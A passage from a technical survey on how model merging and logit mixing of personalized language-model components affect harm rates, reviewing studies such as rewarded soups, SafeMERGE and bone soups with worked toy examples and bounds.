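where d is the distance between the components and K measures how sharply the harm rate can curve downward along the line between them, as it does at the top of a bump. The last term is the amount by which merging can exceed the random draw.

In the one-parameter example, K is 4.8 and d is 2, so the last term is 2.4, or 240 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. If the components were only 0.1 apart, the term would shrink to 0.6 points, and two components at 1.1% could not produce a merged model above 1.7%. So the constraint carries over, with a small allowance, when the components are close enough. But nobody can determine K for a network with billions of parameters, and without K the provider doesn't know how close the components must be. Very similar components would also defeat the purpose, since the user wants a choice between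 noticeably different styles.

A model close to a safe one is therefore not guaranteed to be safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem during training. Zeroth-order methods test slightly altered versions of the current model and use feedback on them to decide how to change it. These versions may violate harmlessness constraints even when the current model meets them. The paper's algorithm uses safety judgments to limit its steps so that, with high probability, every version it runs stays within the constraints. Merging has no such limit and moves directly to new parameters whose safety no one has judged.

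As the one-parameter example shows, the harm rate of a merged model can be far from a straight line between the rates of its two components. If it were linear, a provider could easily calculate the weights it needs. With a playful component that is harmful 5% of the time and a more careful one that is harmful 0.5% of the time, a weight of two thirds on the careful one would give a rate of 2%. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) derives a rule of this kind for blending a task policy with a safe one. The weight on the safe policy is the task policy's safety shortfall divided by the total improvement from switching over completely. The derivation assumes that the safety margin is exactly linear between the two policies, so the rule may not hold for merged parameters.

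### Networks in which averaging goes wrong

Shi and colleagues prove that merging can also fail to produce the best model for the user. Their Theorem 2 shows that the Pareto-optimality hypothesis does not always hold under the usual KL penalty or most of the alternatives. The proof for the KL penalty uses a network small enough to work through by hand.

There are three possible responses and three rewards, each of which gives one point to a different response. The reference model assigns probability 1/3 to each response, and β = 1. The network has two layers. Component 1 sends a signal of 1 through its own hidden unit and multiplies it by 1 to get the first response's logit, and components 2 and 3 do the same for the second and third responses, each with its own unit. Merging scales both of a component's layers by its mixing weight w, so the signal becomes w and the logit becomes w².

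Suppose a user has weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal logits are also 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which give probabilities of about 23%, 32% and 45%. Merging with those weights gives logits of 0, 1/9 and 4/9, or probabilities of about 27%, 30% and 42%. No other mixing weights give the optimal probabilities either. Adding a constant to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the merged logits would have to be t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some t of at least zero. The mixing weights are the square roots of these logits, so they would add up to at least 1.39, but they must add up to 1.

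Merging loses only a small amount of reward here. Theorem 2 proves only that such networks exist, not how often real models behave like them or whether merging makes real models more harmful. But the same arithmetic can weaken a refusal. Suppose the concise and playful components each refuse a dangerous request with a logit of 4 relative to complying, so each complies 1.8% of the time. Each computes the 4 in one hidden unit, as a signal of 2 times a multiplier of 2. If they use different units, an equal merge halves all four numbers, so each unit contributes 1 × 1, the refusal logit drops to 2, and the merged model complies 11.9% of the time. If they use the same unit, merging leaves the 2s unchanged and the rate stays at 1.8%.

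This toy network suggests a reason to do safety training before the components split off from the reference model. A refusal mechanism that the components inherit and leave intact would survive averaging, whereas mechanisms they learn separately might dilute each other. Real networks are far more complex, so this is a hypothesis for the provider to test.

Shi and colleagues also built an extreme case with a real network. In an attention layer, the model multiplies two sets of values called queries and keys. Reversing the sign of the matrices that produce both leaves the product, and so the model's behavior, unchanged. But averaging the reversed and original matrices equally gives zero. The researchers took two T5-large models, one tuned for relevance and one for factuality, and reversed these signs in the last two layers of one. Merging worked about as well as logit mixing on the unmodified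 pair, but did noticeably worse after the reversal. Ordinary tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to flip signs like this, but the experiment shows that even thorough testing of two models' responses can't establish how their merge will behave.

### The weak case with a safety reward

Rame and colleagues included something like a safety reward in one experiment, on image generation. They tuned two versions of a model with 2.2 billion parameters, each for a different measure of beauty, and merging them worked very well. Adding a little of the second version to the first even improved the first's score on its own reward. They then added a third reward, from a detector that estimates how likely an image is to be safe for work by comparing it with a list of unsafe words.

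A model trained on all three of these rewards at once scored higher on them than the merged model. Rame and colleagues suspect that the safety reward was too different from the other two. The safety detector flagged low-quality images less often, so a model could get a better safety score by making worse pictures. They give two reasons why merging does worse when rewards conflict. Tuning on such rewards pushes the component models further apart, which may break linear mode connectivity, and it also increases the ratio M in Lemma 3, which loosens the bound.

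This result is evidence against treating harmlessness as just another objective to merge in. Its implications are less clear for a constraint that every component model already meets. The comparison was with joint training, and the text doesn't report how often the merged model produced unsafe images. Still, the result suggests that findings for similar rewards, such as two measures of beauty, are a poor guide to what happens when safety is one of the objectives.

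The proposed fix is to train first on all three rewards together, then tune a separate component for each reward from that starting point and merge the components. In captioning, Rame and colleagues found that a jointly trained model could also serve as an extra component between two others. Both methods shorten the distance between the weights being averaged. They also require the developer to settle on some trade-offs before training, which rewarded soups was meant to avoid.

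### Personalized soups

Jang and colleagues applied merging to preferences a user might state. Their six components included ones for concise answers, friendly answers, unfriendly answers, and answers pitched at PhD students. The base model was Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions. For each preference, they used 10,000 prompts and had a larger model, Tulu-30B, write candidate answers for GPT-4 to compare. To serve a user, they merged three components, one from each pair of opposed preferences.

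GPT-4 and 24 crowd workers compared the merged models with five alternatives on 50 prompts from the Koala test set and all eight combinations of preferences. The strongest alternative was a single model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt.

| Judge | Merged models, average win rate | Single model trained on all combinations, average win rate | Merged models' win rate against the single model |
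|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Crowd workers | 55.3% | 58.7% | 43.8% |

The two judges disagree about which method is better, and the margins are small. Jang and colleagues also used the same 50 prompts to decide which saved version of each tuned model to keep, which may bias the results in favor of the tuned models. The advantage of merging is clearer when preferences change. When Jang and colleagues added "sassy" and "sarcastic" as styles, merging required training only two new components, while the single model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59% of decided comparisons.

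They did not measure harmlessness. The closest measure was general helpfulness, on which the merged models did about as well as the original Tulu-7B and worse than a model tuned for general preferences. The prompts wouldn't have revealed much harm anyway. They include a request for a holiday itinerary in Switzerland and questions about a lung disease and whether a banana is a fruit or a herb. One of the more sensitive prompts is about how antidepressants can make people suicidal. None is a request for dangerous help, although components trained to be unfriendly or sarcastic seem like good candidates for such a test.

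Fifty prompts would also be too few to check a 2% limit. If a merged model gave no harmful response to any of them, its true harm rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, even if the prompts were a perfect sample of what users ask.

### What came after the soups

Both soup papers date from 2023, and their seven-billion-parameter models are far behind current ones. It is hard to say whether merging newer models would be more or less safe. Rame and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that larger networks are easier to merge, but recent component libraries are also larger, and every added component creates more mixtures that could break a limit.

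In later work, Shi and colleagues proposed mixing logits instead of merging parameters, partly because of Theorem 2. In the three-response network, logit mixing reaches the optimal policy exactly. It also works better than merging when the mixing weights fall outside the usual range. With weights of 3 and −2, a merged model produced only a repeated word. With weights of 2 and −1, where the negative weight was on the component tuned for safer answers, the merged model was still coherent and answered a question about how to burn down a house. Hypothesis 1 does not cover negative weights, so a provider that merges models should not let users set them.

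Other researchers have applied the soup method to new kinds of training. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) merges two models trained to write code by reinforcement learning, with tests of differing strictness as the reward. Varying the mixing weight between the two recovered the same range of trade-offs that had otherwise required a series of training runs. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat across the range, but the failures changed from programs that exceeded their time or memory limits to programs that gave wrong answers.

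A merged model's harm rate could likewise stay at 2% while its harmful responses shifted from rude jokes to medical errors. A provider that recorded only the overall rate would miss the change.

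## Measuring and repairing merged models

Researchers can't calculate a merged model's harm rate from the rates of its components, so they have to run the model and grade its responses. They have done this for several kinds of merge, with very different results. Some researchers merged components that were all about as safe as the model they started from. Others included a component that had lost much of its safety training, or merged a safety-trained model with an earlier version that had none. Researchers call a model aligned if it reliably refuses harmful requests, and several have also tried to repair models that no longer do.

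### When all the components are about equally safe

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tuned five components from each of two aligned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using preference data: one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and two for combinations of these. They merged the five components by 13 methods and, for comparison, tuned single models on a mixture of all the data.

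Most of the methods work with changes instead of whole sets of parameters. If θ₀ is the starting model, component i's change is θᵢ − θ₀, and the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + w₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + w₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …

When the weights sum to one, θ₀ cancels out and the result is an ordinary weighted average. Some methods edit the changes first. TIES keeps only the largest changes and, where components would move a parameter in opposite directions, follows the stronger direction. DARE deletes a random share of each component's changes and scales up the rest. DELLA also deletes at random but is more likely to keep large changes. Yang and colleagues' RESM splits each layer's changes into separate directions, reweights them and drops the weakest.

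To measure safety, the researchers used 1,817 prompts from the SaladBench benchmark and an automatic judge that labeled each response safe or unsafe. Another benchmark, OR-Bench, contains 1,319 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, so a good model should answer them. The table shows the safety scores converted into shares of harmful responses.

| Model | Harmful responses, Llama-3 | Harmful responses, Mistral | Harmless requests answered, Llama-3 |
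|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 21.9% | 27.0% |
| Component tuned for helpfulness | 10.2% | 25.2% | 42.1% |
| Component tuned for harmlessness | 7.6% | 14.6% | 27.9% |
| Plain average of all five components | 8.3% | 18.5% | 41.5% |
| Rewarded soup | 9.1% | 18.6% | 50.1% |
| TIES | 10.9% | 17.9% | 29.1% |
| DELLA with TIES | 12.1% | 18.0% | 70.0% |
| RESM | 10.1% | 15.8% | 69.3% |

The helpfulness component was the most harmful of the five in both model families, and the harmlessness component was the least harmful. None of these models would meet a 2% limit on SaladBench, but the merged models can still be compared with their components.

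The plain average had a harm rate slightly below the mean of its five components' rates, which was 8.9% for Llama-3 and 19.4% for Mistral. Hypothesis 1 of rewarded soups would predict this, although the result covers only one mixture per model family. The more elaborate methods were less reliable, and on Llama-3 three of them produced a model more harmful than the worst component. Those gaps are small given that two equally safe models could differ by about two percentage points by chance on a test of this size.

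A second experiment gave a clearer result. Yang and colleagues took three of the five kinds of data and, as an alternative to merging, trained models on one kind after another. Of the 13 merged Llama-3 models, 12 had harm rates between 10.4% and 14.2%. Every model trained on the same data without merging had a lower rate than those 12, at most 10.2% after training on one kind and 9.5% after training on several in turn. The four-point gap between the worst merge and the worst component is too large to be chance. So even the weaker condition, that a merged model is no more harmful than its worst component, can fail when all the components are about equally safe. The same experiment on Mistral showed no such effect, and the merged models were about as harmful as the original.

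Part of the increase in harmfulness on Llama-3 came from a general drop in refusals. The most harmful merge answered 85.8% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, compared with 27.0% for the original model. But the drop in refusals can't explain the whole increase, because a TIES merge was also worse than the sequentially trained model at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. After two rounds of training, the two answered almost the same share of the harmless requests (78.6% for the merge and 78.0% for the sequentially trained model), but the merge was harmful 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the other model.

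This doesn't show in the paper's summary figures, because its harmlessness score averages the results from SaladBench and OR-Bench. On Llama-3, RESM raised that score by 35%, from 59.07 to 79.60, entirely by reducing needless refusals, while the share of harmful responses rose from 8.8% to 10.1%. The conclusion that merging works better than mixing data also relies on the averaged score. On Llama-3, each of the three models tuned on mixed data gave harmful responses 7.9% of the time, less often than RESM, but on Mistral, RESM was safer than all three.

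### Components tuned on combined rewards

A rewarded soup, with one reward per component, can fall short of the best model if some parameters matter more for one reward than for another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Each component maximizes its own reward, one at (1, 1) and the other at (3, −1). For a user who cares equally about both rewards, the equal merge is (2, 0), with an average reward of −3.5. The best model is (2, −0.6), with an average reward of −2.6. If the developer instead tunes one component on a 60/40 mix of r₁ and r₂ and the other on a 40/60 mix, the equal merge is (2, −0.58), which is close to the best model.

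The mixing weights then have to allow for what each component trained on. If p is the user's weight on r₁, the first component's mixing weight has to satisfy

0.6w₁ + 0.4(1 − w₁) = p,

which gives w₁ = 5p − 2. A user with p = 0.5 gets equal weights. If p is above 0.6, the second weight is negative, and at p = 1 the weights are 3 and −2, the same ones that broke a merged model in the experiments by Shi and colleagues. The components of a bone soup are probably closer together, so these weights should move the merged model less far, but it still lies outside the range that Hypothesis 1 covers.

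Xie and colleagues tested bone soups on Llama 2 7B with one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Bone soups offered better trade-offs than rewarded soups and were easier to control. The researchers measured control by comparing every pair of user weightings and checking whether a larger weight on a reward produced a higher score on it. This held for all pairs with bone soups but only 84% with rewarded soups. So with rewarded soups, moving weight from helpfulness to harmlessness sometimes did not raise the harmlessness score, or did not lower the helpfulness score.

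The experiment suits personalization because the user picks the weights after training, but it is weak evidence about a safety constraint. Xie and colleagues measured harmlessness as an average score from a reward model that picked the better of two responses 74% of the time, and they didn't report how many responses were harmful. Users could also set their weight on harmlessness to zero. Every component was trained partly on harmlessness, but a negative mixing weight can subtract the effect of that training.

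A provider could use the same idea without negative weights by tuning the concise component on 70% conciseness and 30% harmlessness, and the playful one on 70% playfulness and 30% harmlessness. If users can only choose non-negative weights that sum to one, every mixture corresponds to a combined reward with 30% on harmlessness. A fixed share doesn't limit harm, for the same reason that a fixed penalty doesn't, and the provider would still have to measure the merged models.

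### When one component fails

In 2024, developers commonly merged a general assistant with a subject expert, hoping to get one model with both sets of skills. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects refusals. They gave models 1,733 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails test set and graded the responses automatically with Llama Guard 2. The assistant LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 2.1% of the prompts, and the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B to 51.7%.

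A developer who wants an expert model will usually choose the mixing weights that give the most accurate answers. Hammoud and colleagues did this with an automatic search, which tries many sets of weights on questions about the subject, keeps the best and tries similar ones. The model merged with TIES scored 73.2% on biology and medicine, better than either component. It also gave unsafe responses to 20.2% of the harmful prompts, almost ten times the rate of the aligned assistant.

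Other merged models were more harmful than any of their components. The assistant Mistral-7B-Instruct had a harm rate of 8.4%, and two experts in mathematics and science, WizardMath and MAmmoTH-2, had rates of 20.0% and 35.0%. Merging all three with weights chosen for accuracy gave harm rates of 50.9% using TIES and 51.7% using DARE and TIES together.

These methods don't require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so the merged models may have been outside the range between their components. One method in the study, LM-Cocktail, takes an ordinary weighted average of the parameters. Its merge of the same three models had a harm rate of 37.7%, 2.7 points above the worst component, a difference that could be chance. The large failures therefore involved methods that edit or rescale the changes, and a provider can avoid those methods.

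These models are far behind current ones, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest. But the same mechanism could easily cause failures in personalization. A method guided only by a user's choices between outputs, like that of Shen and colleagues, does not screen out a harmful component, and will favor it if the user likes its style.

### Merging an aligned model with its base model

Safety training has side effects. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) show in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that instruction-tuned models are much more overconfident and produce less varied output than the base models they come from, which have only learned to predict text. To undo some of this, they merged each instruction-tuned model with its base model. Their main method, spherical interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line.

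The merges worked well for their purpose. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the tuned version of Gemma-3-12B scored 39.8%. A merge that gave the tuned model a weight of 0.4 scored 44.3% and was much less overconfident.

Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests across the whole range of weights. The first, ToxiGen, concerns toxic language, and a higher score means a safer model.

| Weight on the tuned model | ToxiGen score, Gemma-3-12B | ToxiGen score, Qwen2.5-7B |
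|---|---|---|
| 1 (tuned model) | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 |

If scores changed linearly between the endpoints, they would be about 82 for Gemma and 81 for Qwen at a weight of 0.9. The actual scores were more than 20 points lower. Giving the base model a tenth of the weight removed about two thirds of the difference between the two Gemma models and all of the difference between the two Qwen models. This badly violates Hypothesis 1. Other tests would not have revealed the loss. At the same weight, Gemma still followed 76.2% of instructions on a standard test, compared with 77.1% before merging.

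The exact scores warrant some caution because Gemma's stayed between 43.2 and 43.3 for every weight from 0 to 0.5. That would be odd if the models were writing freely and a grader was counting toxic responses, so they may all have given the same answer to most items. Still, the drop between weights of 1 and 0.9 is far too large to ignore.

The second test, WMDP, measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so lower scores are safer. The merged models stayed within a few points of the originals, but most scored slightly higher than both. Merging tends to raise accuracy on exams, and may do so for hazardous subjects too.

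Hu and colleagues argue that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Their Qwen results contradict this, since all nine merged models scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. Matching the base model's safety also wouldn't be enough for a company whose customers expect an aligned model. Hu and colleagues warn that anyone who uses such a merge must test its safety thoroughly.

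### Which case is closest to personal preferences

The concise and playful components come from the same aligned reference model, and both have passed a safety test, so they are closest to the components that Yang and colleagues merged. But two of those five components were trained on harmlessness data, while a reward for jokes or short answers does nothing to maintain refusals. Each method also produced one merged model per experiment, whereas a personalized service would offer a range of weights. None of the studies described here merged adapters fitted to individual users and then counted the harmful responses.

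Starting from an aligned reference model does give some reason for optimism. If the merge weights are non-negative and sum to one, the merged model's change from the reference is the weighted average of the components' changes. That average can't be longer than the longest change, so the merged model is never further from the reference than its most distant component. If the playful and concise rewards push some parameters in opposite directions, an equal merge moves those parameters back toward their original values.

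In the earlier example of a harmful model halfway between two safe ones, this would mean that a reference model in the middle was itself harmful. An aligned reference model makes that failure less likely. It can't rule out others, because there may be harmful models at the same distance from the reference in a direction neither component took. The second Llama-3 experiment shows this risk is real. The argument also fails for negative weights and for methods that add up changes and scale them.

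A provider could move into one of the worse cases by accident. If the playful component is dangerous on a kind of request the tests didn't include, one component has in fact failed. Or someone might mix in a little of the base model to make the playful style livelier, since base models write more varied text.

### Merging back toward the aligned model

Tuning an aligned model for an ordinary task often weakens its refusals, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, propose the simplest repair, which is to undo part of the tuning:

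θ = (1 − w)θ_aligned + wθ_tuned.

They tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families for reasoning, medical advice, writing code and using software tools, three times for each task. They picked w by task performance, then tested the merged models with direct requests for harmful help. Merging often brought the harm rate close to that of the aligned model while maintaining or improving task performance. It needed no safety data or further training. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to restrain training, helped only slightly.

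In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of merge on four models, tuned either for school mathematics or for questions about medical research. On a set of harmful requests called DirectHarm, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally gave harmful responses 11.3% of the time. Tuning it for mathematics raised this to 28.3%, and merging lowered it to 13.5%, while accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Merging sometimes reduced accuracy much more. For Qwen2.5, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 65.7%, and the harm rate fell from 22.1% to 17.7%, still above the original 14.2%.

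This repair is not guaranteed to work. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the original Qwen2 model gave harmful answers 11.5% of the time, the version tuned on medical questions 13.2%, and their merge 14.5%. The difference may well be chance, but nothing in the formula prevents a merge from being more harmful than both of the models it combines. The experiments by Hu and colleagues also show that safety can change sharply along a line between two models. Merging a tuned model back with its original probably works better than merging it with a base model because brief tuning moves a model only a short distance.

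For the personalized system, merging back means adding the reference model as a third component. If the provider keeps a share k of the user's changes, the merged model is

θ = θ_ref + k(w₁(θ₁ − θ_ref) + w₂(θ₂ − θ_ref)).

Setting k = 0.5 halves every change. If style depends roughly linearly on these changes, the answers will be only about half as playful or concise as the user wanted. Farn and colleagues measured task performance, which can hold up under a smaller change, but a smaller change may not satisfy a user who wants a strong style.

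### Merging in an alignment component

Merging the aligned model back in works only if it still has what the merged model lacks and the provider can accept a weaker version of everything else. A provider can also treat alignment as a skill and give it its own component. MergeAlign, proposed by Thakkar, More and colleagues in 2024, combines the changes that produced an expert model with those that produced an aligned one.

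The result depends on how much weight the aligned component gets. Hammoud and colleagues proposed a way to choose that weight. An uncensored model first writes harmful questions. Each model to be merged answers them, and the method keeps one refusal per question. The expert models then write and answer questions about their own subjects. Using 1,000 examples of each kind, the method searches for mixing weights that make the merged model reproduce both the refusals and the expert answers.

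| Models merged with TIES | Harm rates of the components | Weights chosen for accuracy alone | Weights chosen for accuracy and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 and OpenBioLLM | 2.1%, 51.7% | 20.2% | 4.0% |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 | 8.5%, 35.2% | 38.4% | 21.9% |
| Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH-2 | 8.4%, 20.0%, 35.0% | 50.9% | 23.4% |

The safety gains were large, and the loss in usefulness was small. The safer merge of LLaMA-3 and OpenBioLLM scored 73.6% on biology and medicine, compared with 74.1% for the most accurate merge found by trying many settings by hand. Running the search for twice as long lowered the harm rate further, to 2.7%, but accuracy dropped to 72.2%.

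In each row of the table, however, the repaired model is still much more harmful than the aligned component. For LLaMA-3, the rate almost doubled, from 2.1% in the aligned component to 4.0% in the repaired model. The search looks for a good compromise on its own examples and has no hard limit, so it returns a set of weights even if none is both safe and accurate. It also needs at least one well-aligned model in the group, as Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge, because the merged model's refusals have to come from one of its components.

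A provider could use the same method for the concise and playful components, with the reference model as a source of refusals. But the search would have to adjust only the reference model's share, with the user setting the balance between the two styles. Otherwise the search might reduce harm by changing the balance the user asked for.

### Merging only the layers that drifted

Both of these repairs change the whole model, although tuning may have damaged only part of it. SafeMERGE, the method of Djuhera and colleagues, looks for the damaged layers and leaves the rest alone. It works on low-rank adapters and has four steps:

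1. Tune a separate safe adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Between 100 and 2,500 examples are enough, and the developer can reuse the adapter for other tasks.
2. For each layer, subtract the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model. The difference, V, shows how alignment training changed that layer.
3. Use V to test the task adapter's change to the layer, Δ. The program multiplies Δ by C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which emphasizes the directions in which alignment training made the largest changes. It then computes the cosine similarity between Δ and CΔ, which is 1 if they point the same way.
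4. If the similarity is below a cutoff, replace Δ with a weighted average of Δ and the safe adapter's change to that layer. Otherwise keep Δ.

The best cutoffs were between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the model. The table gives the results for mathematics, with harm rates on DirectHarm.

| Model | Harm rate, original | Harm rate, tuned | Harm rate, merged back | Harm rate, SafeMERGE | Accuracy, tuned | Accuracy, merged back | Accuracy, SafeMERGE |
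|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% | 27.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 8.8% | 78.2% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% | 70.1% | 69.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 10.1% | 77.0% | 65.7% | 78.4% |

SafeMERGE reduced harm more than merging back did in all four cases. The results for medical questions were similar, except that the two methods tied on harm for Llama 2. Across both tasks, SafeMERGE's largest loss of accuracy was 0.4 points, on Llama 2, and the other three models improved slightly. Those three models also had lower harm rates than the originals. Merging back toward the original model would be unlikely to achieve this, so the improvement must come from the safe adapter, which adds safety training that the original never had.

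The merging method mattered here too. In step 4, a plain weighted average worked well, and DARE did about as well. TIES was inconsistent. It worked for Llama 2 on mathematics but failed on the medical questions and on the other three models. TIES also produced several of the most harmful merges in the other studies, possibly because it discards small changes. If refusals depend on many small changes spread across a layer, TIES would remove them while keeping the large changes that matter for the task. This is speculation, and Yang and colleagues found TIES no worse than a plain average on Mistral.

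How the method picks layers also matters, because a large change to a layer isn't necessarily a dangerous one. When Djuhera and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with Euclidean distance, Llama 3.1's accuracy in mathematics fell to 42.1%, and its harm rate was 17.4%, twice that of the standard version.

Even so, the repaired models gave harmful responses to between 7.5% and 11.1% of the DirectHarm requests, several times the 2% limit. These requests are deliberately harmful, but the provider in the running example also included such requests among its prompts. The method doesn't bound the harm rate for any other set of requests. Its check uses only parameters, so a layer can pass and still contribute to harmful answers. Djuhera and colleagues also left out jailbreaks. Their comparison showing the best cutoff for Qwen2 uses the same mathematics and DirectHarm tests as the main results,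 so those results may look slightly better than they would on new requests.

A provider would also have to decide whether to apply the repair before or after merging the user's components. Repairing each component once would take less computation, but a merged layer can fail the check even when its components pass. Suppose a layer has only two parameters, and multiplying by C leaves the first unchanged and divides the second by ten. The concise component changes only the first parameter and the playful component changes only the second, each by 1. Multiplying by C doesn't alter the direction of either change, so both have a similarity of 1 and pass. Merging them with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 gives the change (0.25, 0.75), which C turns into (0.25, 0.075). Their similarity is only 0.58, so the merged layer fails.

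The check therefore has to run on the merged change. It needs neither retraining nor a GPU, so a provider could run it for every new set of weights. Grading the repaired model's responses takes longer, and the provider would also have to repeat it for each set.

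## Mixing next-token probabilities

Logit mixing averages the components' log-probabilities instead of their parameters, so the mixture's policy can be derived from theirs with simple algebra. The derivation shows why logit mixing can give users a real blend, and how the blend can break the 2% limit even when both components meet it.

### Averaging logits averages the rewards

Suppose the provider tuned component i on a reward rᵢ minus a penalty for harm, with its own safety multiplier λᵢ. If the tuning worked perfectly, the closed form for a tuned model gives

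πᵢ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢc(x, y))/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to", since the right side doesn't yet sum to one. Averaging log-probabilities with weights wᵢ is the same as raising each component's probability to the power wᵢ and multiplying the results. The weights sum to one, so the reference model's probability comes through unchanged, and the exponents add up:

Π πᵢ^wᵢ ∝ π_ref · exp((Σ wᵢrᵢ − (Σ wᵢλᵢ)c)/β).

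This is the closed form again, with the averaged reward in place of a single one. The mixture is therefore the policy that perfect tuning on the averaged objective would have produced, which merging does not guarantee. Shi and colleagues proved this result for the mixture in 2024, extended it to several other penalties for straying from the reference model, and called the method multi-objective decoding. The derivation requires the components to share a reference model and a value of β. If one component were tuned with half the β, its reward would count twice as much.

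The reference model can also be one of the components. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that giving a tuned model weight w and its reference model weight 1 − w is equivalent to tuning with β/w instead of β. The paper gives an example in which mixtures based on Zephyr-7B are asked how to make a fake credit card. With no weight on the aligned model, the response listed the steps. At a weight of 1/6, it condemned the crime but still offered a general overview, and at a weight of 1 it was a firm warning. A provider that mixes in an unaligned reference model to make the output more varied would gradually undo the alignment as it increased that model's weight.

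The formula also averages the penalties for harm, so the mixture's safety multiplier is Σ wᵢλᵢ. If the concise component needed a multiplier of 1 and the playful one needed 5, an equal mixture has a multiplier of 3, which may not be enough. Each λᵢ offsets the advantage that harmful responses have over the alternatives under one reward, but that advantage can be larger under the averaged reward than under either reward alone.

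### Two safe components and a harmful mixture

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: *a*, which is short and plain; *b*, which is long and playful; and *h*, which is harmful, short and funny.

| Response | Concise component | Playful component | Equal logit mixture | Mixture with the multiplier raised by 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 97.99% | 0.01% | 24.9% | 49% |
| b | 0.01% | 97.99% | 24.9% | 49% |
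| h | 2% | 2% | 50.3% | 2% |

For each response, equal mixing multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root. This gives about 0.0099 for a and for b, and 0.02 for the harmful response h. After rescaling, h has about half of the total probability because it is the only response that is reasonably likely under both components.

To see why the multiplier is too small, suppose that the reference model gives each response a probability of one third and that β = 1. The components' probabilities then fit a conciseness reward that gives a and h 9.19 points and b none, and a playfulness reward that gives b and h 9.19 points and a none. Each component needs a multiplier of 3.89 to keep harm at 2%, so the mixture's multiplier is also 3.89. But in the mixture a and b each get only about 4.6 points, while the harmful response h still gets 9.19. The multiplier has to rise by about 3.9, to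 7.79, to bring the harm rate back to 2%. The provider would have to recalibrate it for a user with other weights.

Logit mixing favors responses that the components agree on, which makes it attractive but also causes this failure. Suppose we add a fourth response that is short, witty and harmless, and each component gives it 2% of the time, at the expense of its favorite answer. This response is the blend the user asked for. An equal mixture gives it about 34% of the time, whereas tossing a coin between the components would produce it only 2% of the time. The harmful response also rises to about 34%, for the same reason.

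### Overlap limits the damage

The example is extreme because the two components have almost nothing in common. A short proof shows how the harm rate depends on their overlap. Let H be the set of harmful responses to a prompt and Pᵢ(H) the probability that component i gives one of them. The mixture's harm rate is

P_mix(H) = (Σ Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ over harmful y)/Z, where Z = Σ Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ over all y.

A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Applied to the ratios πᵢ(y)/Pᵢ(H), this gives

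Π (πᵢ(y)/Pᵢ(H))^wᵢ ≤ Σ wᵢπᵢ(y)/Pᵢ(H).

Now add up both sides over all harmful responses. For each component, the ratios on the right sum to one, so the whole right side is Σ wᵢ = 1. Multiplying both sides by Π Pᵢ(H)^wᵢ gives Hölder's inequality, and dividing by Z gives the bound:

P_mix(H) ≤ Π Pᵢ(H)^wᵢ / Z ≤ τ/Z.

The last step assumes that every component meets the limit on this prompt. The same argument, applied to all responses instead of only the harmful ones, shows that Z is at most 1. If every component has a positive weight, Z equals 1 only when the components all agree. In the three-response example, Z is 0.0398 and 0.02/0.0398 is 50.3%, so the bound can be exact.

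The provider's limit applies to the average over prompts, and a similar bound holds for that average. If Z is at least 0.8 on every prompt, the average harm rate can't exceed 2.5%.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used the same quantity to prevent models from reproducing copyrighted text. They showed that for an equal mixture of two models, Z is one minus the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the distance between two distributions. In one example, two models each recite a different memorized text half the time and otherwise behave identically. Z is only 0.5, yet the mixture never recites either text, because each text has zero probability under the other model.

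So low overlap permits a high harm rate but doesn't imply one. If the concise and playful components tend to produce different harmful responses, mixing can suppress both kinds. Components tuned from one reference model may well share harmful responses inherited from it, and mixing doesn't suppress those.

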